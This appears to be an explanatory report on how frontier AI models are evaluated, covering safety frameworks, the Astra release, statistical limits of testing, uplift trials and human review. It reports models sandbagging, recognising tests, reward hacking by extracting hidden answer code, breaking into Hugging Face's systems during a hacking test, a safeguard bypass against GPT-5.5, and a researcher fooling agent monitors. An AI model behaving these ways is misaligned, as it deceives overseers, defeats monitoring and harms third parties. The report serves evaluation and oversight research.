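# Whether frontier AI evaluations should be rigorous and human-mediated, and why parts of the industry resist

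## What a frontier AI evaluation is and what depends on its result

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its developer can stop it from doing harm. Most of the argument about evaluations concerns *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before one of these companies releases a new model, its staff test the model for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The results affect whether the company releases the model, when, to whom, and with what protections.

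People disagree about how careful such tests need to be, how much of the work software can take over, and whether a bad result should be able to delay a release.

### What a test consists of

A language model on its own mostly takes in text and produces text. To do a longer task, such as searching for a flaw in a web browser, it needs a *harness*: the prompts, tools, memory and control software it works through. Evaluators therefore always test a model together with a harness, and the choice of harness affects the result a good deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.5 model did better in long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the important parts stayed in view. Results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government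 body, raised a model's budget on a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million.

*Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A low score after half-hearted elicitation is weak evidence of safety, because a more patient attacker may get better performance from the same model.

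*Safeguards* are the filters, monitors and trained refusals that developers use to prevent harmful use or behaviour. To measure what a model is capable of, an evaluator needs them removed, because a refusal looks much like an inability to answer. Developers therefore often supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer any request. To test whether the safeguards work, an evaluator has to leave them on and attack them. It is easy to mistake one kind of test for the other. After an incident during its own hacking tests, AISI had to explain that it had deliberately switched off the developers' filters, and that the public could not buy the models in that condition.

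### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff get the model first and can test it during training. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. METR, a research nonprofit, is best known for estimating the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given reliability. It also tests models for particular companies. Anthropic reported that METR's findings on Claude Fable 5.1 agreed with its own view that the model remained well below the company's human researchers. Apollo Research tests models for deception. In one test, it led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its deployment, and found that the model did not begin to answer worse.

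The two government bodies that matter most here are AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and tests them both before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on May 5, 2026, announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

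AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) sets out a plan for fitting careful tests into the short time before a launch. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, specialists spend a week or two trying to get more out of the model by hand. If the model shows a large jump in ability, experts spend several weeks attacking it, perhaps with experiments involving human volunteers. AISI presented this as an ideal it was still working towards. The plan also depends on developers giving testers access before release. Anthropic declined to do this for Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

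### From a score to a required safeguard

A test result has consequences mainly because developers have written down in advance what they will do about it. These documents have various names, but this report calls them all *safety frameworks*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found that nine used *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company must add protection. Nine also set conditions for halting a planned release. The frameworks most often cover the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and automate AI research. California and the European Union now have rules that call for such documents, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate one to align with those rules.

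OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two thresholds in each area of risk. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model is at the Critical level if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. Safeguards must then also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

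No test measures "meaningful help" directly, so someone has to decide which tests stand in for it and what score counts as worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on a model released in September 2026, describes how the company did this. OpenAI assumed that the main obstacle for a novice is practical laboratory skill, so it used four sets of questions about planning and fixing experiments. On one set, 322 questions on virology, Astra scored 56%. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile of a group of 36 had scored.

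The second set had 60 questions and a threshold of 80%, and whether Astra passed depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI used the higher score to avoid underestimating the model. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four sets, and OpenAI treated it as High, though it acknowledged that laboratory studies with real people might change that conclusion.

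The cutoff scores for Critical have weaker support. In one task, the model had to predict how small changes to a protein would affect its function. OpenAI set the cutoff at 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it conceded that the figure was difficult to set. Astra scored 0.40. This is some evidence that the model was below the Critical threshold, but how much depends on whether 0.60 was the right cutoff, and no experiment has settled that.

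Other developers face the same problem. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but had not crossed the higher threshold for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

A company also writes this kind of framework itself and can rewrite it. Anthropic's first version, from 2023, included a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate protections were not ready in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes the February 2026 version as substantially changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the text now in force, has the company publish risk reports and provides for outsiders to review them.

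### One model from first test to release

In early August 2026, OpenAI's staff were running routine internal evaluations on Astra, an unfinished model. Its scores on the cyber tests were so high that on August 7 OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Roughly, a model at that level can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

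Because Critical calls for protection during development, OpenAI immediately restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on its latest models. That pause was partly a response to the test result and partly a response to a recent incident in which other OpenAI models, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

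Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's security experts then had it attack a real browser. They could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack. The experts found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked for another attempt on the official release, which took 12 more hours.

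Outside organizations also tested Astra. Irregular, a security company, gave it 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold is defined in terms of hardened systems, so a company that wanted to stay below it might have cited this result. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested Astra's biology capabilities, and AISI had limited time to examine how far an overseer could follow its reasoning.

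The remaining decision was whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on them, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by September 1 that the threshold was met and the safeguards were sufficient. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI went ahead with the release and treated this finding as something to keep investigating.

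### Four questions that get run together

When NIST announced its agreements in May 2026, supporters and critics often addressed different issues. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) collected some of the reactions. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, feared that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington". Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, wanted reviews finished within days or weeks. Both were worried about waiting for permission, but NIST described the agreements as being about measurement, information-sharing and voluntary improvements. The director of CAISI defended them as independent and rigorous science, which is a good answer to doubts about the quality of the work but doesn't address the worry about waiting for permission.

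It helps to ask four separate questions about an evaluation. One is how rigorous it is, or how well its design and evidence support the conclusion people draw from it. Rigor includes checking whether the model had already seen the answers.

Evaluations also differ in the role people play. People can attack the model, take the same test for comparison, mark the model's answers or make the final judgement. Human involvement is separate from rigour, since a well-designed automated test can be more rigorous than a careless review by experts.

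Third, testers vary in how independent they are. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers to pay outside assessors regardless of their results, and that it reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. An assessor on those terms can choose its own methods but still needs OpenAI's consent to publish its findings.

A bad result could stop Astra's release in the sense that OpenAI's own rules barred the launch until OpenAI was satisfied. The framework gave no outsider a veto. Requiring *release approval*, under which a model stays unreleased until an outside body consents, would be a much bigger step.

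Someone can care a great deal about the first three and still reject that step. Suppose a virologist named Ruth designs a trial of a new model. She recruits 200 students, gives half of them the model, and asks experts to mark everyone's laboratory plans without knowing who had it. A charity pays for the work, and the developer has no say in what she publishes. The students with the model do much better. Ruth publishes the figures a week before the launch and urges the company to wait. She would have refused to run a sloppier trial, leave the marking to software, or let the company check its own product. Then a senator proposes a law under which a result like hers would block a release, and Ruth opposes it. She says that her trial might be wrong and that she doesn't trust a government office to lift a ban quickly.

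## What makes an evaluation rigorous

A trial's rigor depends on the claim it is used to support. Ruth's trial would support the claim that students write better laboratory plans with the model than without it. It wouldn't show that the students could carry out the plans, and it would be poor evidence of how much the model helps a trained biologist.

Claims about dangerous models usually depend on two inferences, one from a test score to an ability and another from that ability to a risk of real harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, treats both as part of an assessment's validity. The second inference is easiest when a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older one that the developer already considers safe. If it scores higher, the developer can test the model on one obstacle that experts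 think would stop an attacker, as OpenAI did when it assumed that a novice's main problem is laboratory skill. A low score is weak evidence of safety if the experts picked the wrong obstacle. The developer can also have novices rehearse a harmless version of an attack's main steps, some with the model and some without. This takes longer but doesn't require guessing in advance which step is hardest.

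### Different claims need different tests

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators separates claims about the best a model can do, claims that one system outperforms another, and claims about how well safeguards hold.

The guidance recommends measuring a model's best performance with the strongest credible setup, using the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. The evaluator should report all of these, along with the time and money spent, so that readers can judge whether a determined user could have got better results from the model.

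A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR measures time horizons this way. When it enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new conditions. If each model has its own harness, the result partly compares harnesses, which differ a great deal. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site, describes a $22,000 experiment in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the setup. But a shared harness may lack something one model needs to do well, so a fair comparison can be a poor estimate of what the models could do.

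To support a claim about safeguards, evaluators need to test them against the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could plausibly mount. When AISI attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to build a harness that repeated a successful bypass at every turn of a conversation. The attack took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. If AISI had only typed in one suspicious prompt after another, it could have missed this attack, and its result would have applied only to attackers who do the same.

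OpenAI then changed the safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, AISI could not check the final ones because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside testers had also found ways past the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious ones they had verified. That is useful evidence, but AISI could not try its six-hour attack on the launch version.

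### Low scores that hide an ability

An evaluator who stops a test too early can underestimate the model. In AISI's simulated network attacks, scores were still rising at the largest token budget tested, so they were only a lower bound on the model's ability.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined whether the same thing happens outside hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The researchers, most of them at AISI, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models tasks from five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts, it received feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right, and in the other five, it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer. The budgets ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, well above what most published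 tests allow.

Compared with the usual budget, the larger one added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. It added only 0.3 points on the medical benchmark and on one of the two programming benchmarks. The averages for mathematics and expert knowledge are rough because the spread around each was nearly as large as the average itself, and the mathematics result comes from just 12 problems. Still, the study is good evidence that no single budget suits every subject. The researchers also examined earlier data from 71 hacking tasks, on which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

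On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points to its score when it learned whether each one was right, and 9 when it did not. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while someone growing a virus may wait days or weeks. A test that tells the model when it is right is therefore a reasonable imitation of hacking, but it gives faster feedback than someone growing a virus would get.

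Small token budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that the computing a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it on fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower hacking tasks, researchers estimated that the best models have an 80% chance of completing a task of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and one of about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in that collection takes 12 hours, and once a model has solved everything in a test, its score gives little idea of how much more it can do. AISI had already run into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which solved nearly all of the longest tasks with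 only 2.5 million tokens.

A small token budget can also distort comparisons between models, even if every model gets the same budget. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a small budget shrinks the measured gap between them. For models released over the past year, AISI found that progress in hacking looked about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

A single long run is not very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The total is much higher because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so each gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

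This makes it hard to decide which score to report. Evaluators often choose the point where the curve flattens, but METR (2026) notes that some curves may never flatten. Evaluators could instead fix a target score and report the least spending needed to reach it. AISI and Irregular favor the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts and each attempt costs $10. An attacker would need only about $200 for each success, even though the 5% score looks reassuring.

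Refusals can also hide an ability, as they did in Astra's biology tests. OpenAI's guidance asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected.

Sometimes the task itself is faulty because a file is missing or the scoring requires a detail that the instructions never mention. An unsigned blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks in 2026*, reports that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a command-line benchmark, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Some had time limits too short for any valid solution. After the repairs, one combination of model and harness gained 12.1 points without any change to the model. Developers also make such mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical benchmark 19 days after release because it had set up the original test wrongly.

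### High scores that exaggerate one

A model can score well because it saw the answers in training or found them online during the test. Evaluators call this *contamination*. Contamination was the reason OpenAI tested Astra on newly disclosed browser flaws after it scored perfectly on older ones. Fresh or private tasks are the best protection. An evaluator can also check whether the model can reproduce details of a task before starting it.

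*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. For example, a programming test might leave the official solution in the project's history, where the model can copy it. The final answer then looks correct, so someone has to examine how the model reached it. METR more than halved its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon after human reviewers made this check.

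A genuine success can also lead people to expect too much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on questions most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every try.

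Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had already got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in ordinary use.

Whether the 97% or the 86% matters more depends on the claim being tested. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so a test of dangerous ability should give credit for a single success in several tries. Someone who relies on a model to refuse harmful requests needs it to refuse every time. OpenAI scored some of its attacks on Astra by this stricter standard, passing the model only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of giving unsafe help on each attempt, independently of the others,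 63% of attackers who try 100 times will succeed at least once.

### Tests that the model recognizes

A model may also do badly on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*. Evaluators look for it by giving the model a reason to fail. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

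GPT-5.5 did not deliberately underperform, even when Apollo led it to expect that high scores might block its deployment. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. Apollo also read the model's written reasoning for signs of *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested. It found moderate or stronger signs in 52% of the samples with the incentive and 0% of the comparison samples without it. Some of the reasoning called the test a "sandbagging/deception eval".

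The incentive itself probably revealed the test to the model. A model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave honestly because of it, so the good result would be weak evidence about its behavior at other times. However, even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model was right in about 99% of those samples. So it did well whether or not it wrote about being tested. But a model can recognize a test without writing that down, and Apollo's method could not detect this.

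The problem grew with later models. According to the news site Transformer, Astra wrote about being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Apollo concluded that this made its tests of Astra considerably less useful. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models did, so the true rate of awareness may be higher than the measured one.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester makes *n* independent attempts to produce a failure, such as a model giving instructions for a weapon, and never succeeds. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would make a record of no failures even less likely.

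We can find the bound by taking the natural logarithm of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can rule out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, and at that rate a service with a million relevant requests a day could still fail 100 times a day. If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each trial, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or five weeks for a team of 25 working 40 hours a week. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, and outside testers often have less time than that.

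Even one failure weakens the result. With one failure in 30,000 trials, the upper bound rises to about 1 in 6,300.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every failure. If they miss one in five, the tester needs 37,500 trials to reach the same bound. The trials must be independent, too. Suppose the tester makes 30,000 prompts by rewording 300 originals, and all the versions of an original succeed or fail together. The tester then has only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1%.

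The hardest assumption to meet is that the trials resemble what will happen after release. Attackers don't choose prompts at random. AISI's experts took six hours to find a method that broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it then worked on everything they tried. Even many trials of ordinary prompts without a failure would have been almost no evidence that such a method didn't exist. And if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a clean record is evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

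For these reasons, evaluations are better at showing that a danger exists than at showing that it doesn't. Astra needed 29 hours to build its first working attack on a real browser. If OpenAI's experts had stopped the test after 24, they would have recorded a failure, and the model would have been just as dangerous. Contamination or reward hacking can also produce a false success, but people can usually check a success, for example by running the attack again on a clean machine. There is no similar check for a failure, since a better harness or a larger budget might always have changed the result.

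Testers can still build a reasonable case that a model lacks an ability if it fails much easier versions of a task and its score stops rising as the budget grows. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off on AISI's 20-hour network attack, and McFadyen and colleagues think the model had probably reached the limit of its ability. AISI is now trying to work out the smallest budget at which a low score is meaningful evidence that a model lacks an ability.

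This kind of case is harder to make about a model's tendencies, such as whether it will deceive people. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to hide them. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't determine whether a model has improved or is hiding its bad tendencies, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI accepts part of this. Six days after Astra's release, it added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

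### Standards for reporting and for evaluators

An outsider can check for these problems only if the developer describes the test in enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these descriptions in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and frontier developers. The standard so far covers question-and-answer benchmarks and similar tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under STREAM, a company's report on a new model should explain what each evaluation tests, how the company ran it, and how the results affected its decisions.

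Outsiders can use STREAM as a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. Such a checklist can reveal that a developer left out its token budget or its treatment of refusals, but not whether the budget was large enough. A developer could also report everything on the checklist and still have run a poor test.

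Public bodies have begun to publish similar advice. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and the uses it should inform, as well as its method. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document in July that stresses the role of third-party evaluators.

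AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, concerns how evaluators work. SecureBio, which tested Astra's biology capabilities, assesses every model under principles that build on AEF-1 and are meant to keep its assessments independent and transparent. It has also published reports separate from the developers', including one on GPT-5.5, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's summary of its findings.

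## What people add to an evaluation

An automatic score measures how many virology questions a model answers correctly, but not whether a student using the model could keep a dish of cells alive. The surest way to find that out is to have students try it in a laboratory. An evaluation is *human-mediated* if people do part of the work that produces its result. They may be the subjects of an experiment, attack the model's safeguards, take the model's test for comparison, check how the model reached its answers, or judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the developer's claim. These jobs require different people and go wrong in different ways.

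### People as experimental subjects

If the danger is a person misusing a model, an evaluator needs to know what the person and the model can do together. An *uplift trial* compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. It can reveal problems that a benchmark misses. Experts write many benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

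*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them four hours of laboratory time a day for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools.

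The participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models but no laboratory instruction, and they had to work out which materials to request.

Before the trial began, the researchers registered that they would judge it by how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who measured the samples didn't know which group each came from. These precautions make it harder for researchers to favor the result they expect.

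Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect.

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. They calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if access to a model doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If access tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%. For an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, they would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect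 is correspondingly wide, ranging from cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measurements favored the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added the pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices modestly.

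The researchers also recorded how people used the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Of the people with models, 40% never uploaded a picture to one. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong in the cloning task, and the novices struggled to get accurate answers from them.

A better model could remove some of those obstacles, which is one reason the result goes out of date quickly. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week, when most of their work was done. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and Astra followed in September with a virology score well above OpenAI's threshold for concern. People are also getting better at using these tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that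 frontier models could do.

The trial was also expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours, and the staff and laboratory were additional costs.

People willing to work without AI are also becoming hard to find. In a study of software developers by METR (2026), participants proposed tasks knowing they might have to do any of them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If many participants do this, the study leaves out the tasks AI helps with most and underestimates AI's effect.

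METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem. Participants all had eight hours of their own working time for the same task, making a model-training script run faster. Some used Claude Fable 5 and others the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose an easier task. But the pilot measures only the gain from one model to the next, on a single task. To measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do with a search engine, a developer still needs a group like Hong's.

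### People as attackers

In *red teaming*, people or programs act as attackers and try to make a model fail. A fixed list of harmful requests tests a model only on those requests, while a human attacker can look at a refusal, form a theory about what caused it, and try something that isn't on the list. Experts working this way carried out AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards, which OpenAI describes in its guidance.

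People can also play the part of a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of the organization's researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

This weakness was real but less dangerous than it might seem, because the researcher could plan in private, while current models do much of their planning for hard tasks in written reasoning that a monitor can read. METR concluded that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that current models would therefore find the same attack very hard.

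The result of an attack by people always depends partly on the attackers. A team of specialists failing after a month is stronger evidence that safeguards work than two generalists failing after an afternoon, so a report needs to state who attacked, for how long, and with what access. Very capable attackers can make safeguards look too weak, since they may break ones that no likely criminal could. OpenAI's guidance warns that an unrealistically large budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

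### People as the comparison group

Astra's score on virology questions would mean little if nobody knew how virologists do on them. OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of scores from only 36 virologists. If those 36 were a random sample of virologists, the true 80th percentile could plausibly lie between about the 24th-lowest score in the group and the 34th. Astra passed the threshold by a wide margin, so the uncertainty may not have mattered much, but it would matter for a model that scored 33%, just above the threshold.

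METR relies more heavily on comparison with humans. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) introduced the measure, leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, meaning they had an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert that long. The models usually finish faster.

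METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of 2 hours and 8 hours average to 4. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

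chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 6 hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 1.5-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 24-hour task.

The human times are less exact than the curve suggests. METR hires people who have never seen the project, so a 2-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, notes that METR has played down its data on how reliably people finish tasks, because the participants had little incentive to complete long ones. For some tasks, METR has no reliable human time and uses an expert's estimate instead.

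*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates how much these problems matter. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task on which half the people give up looks shorter than it should. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 6 hours could then really be anywhere from 2.6 to 14 hours.

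However, the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's contractors are all too slow by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the rate of growth stays the same. The human times are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has reached a capability threshold. The rate could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more of METR's data.

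Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

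### People who check what the model did

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 in spring 2026, the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of these successes came from reward hacking. When METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

This changes how often someone would expect the model to succeed. With *β* again set at 1, the formula above implies a 50% chance of completing a 13-hour task if the model's horizon is 13 hours, and about 32% if it is 6 hours. The automatic scorer had accepted the shortcuts because it checked whether the final result met the requirements.

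METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each model. Its staff, with help from keyword searches and language models, flag the attempts that look suspicious. Several people then read the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the score. They don't read every attempt, so one that uses a shortcut still counts as a success if nobody flags it. The attempts could in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because software breaks and tasks need repair.

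The review affected the result even more with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

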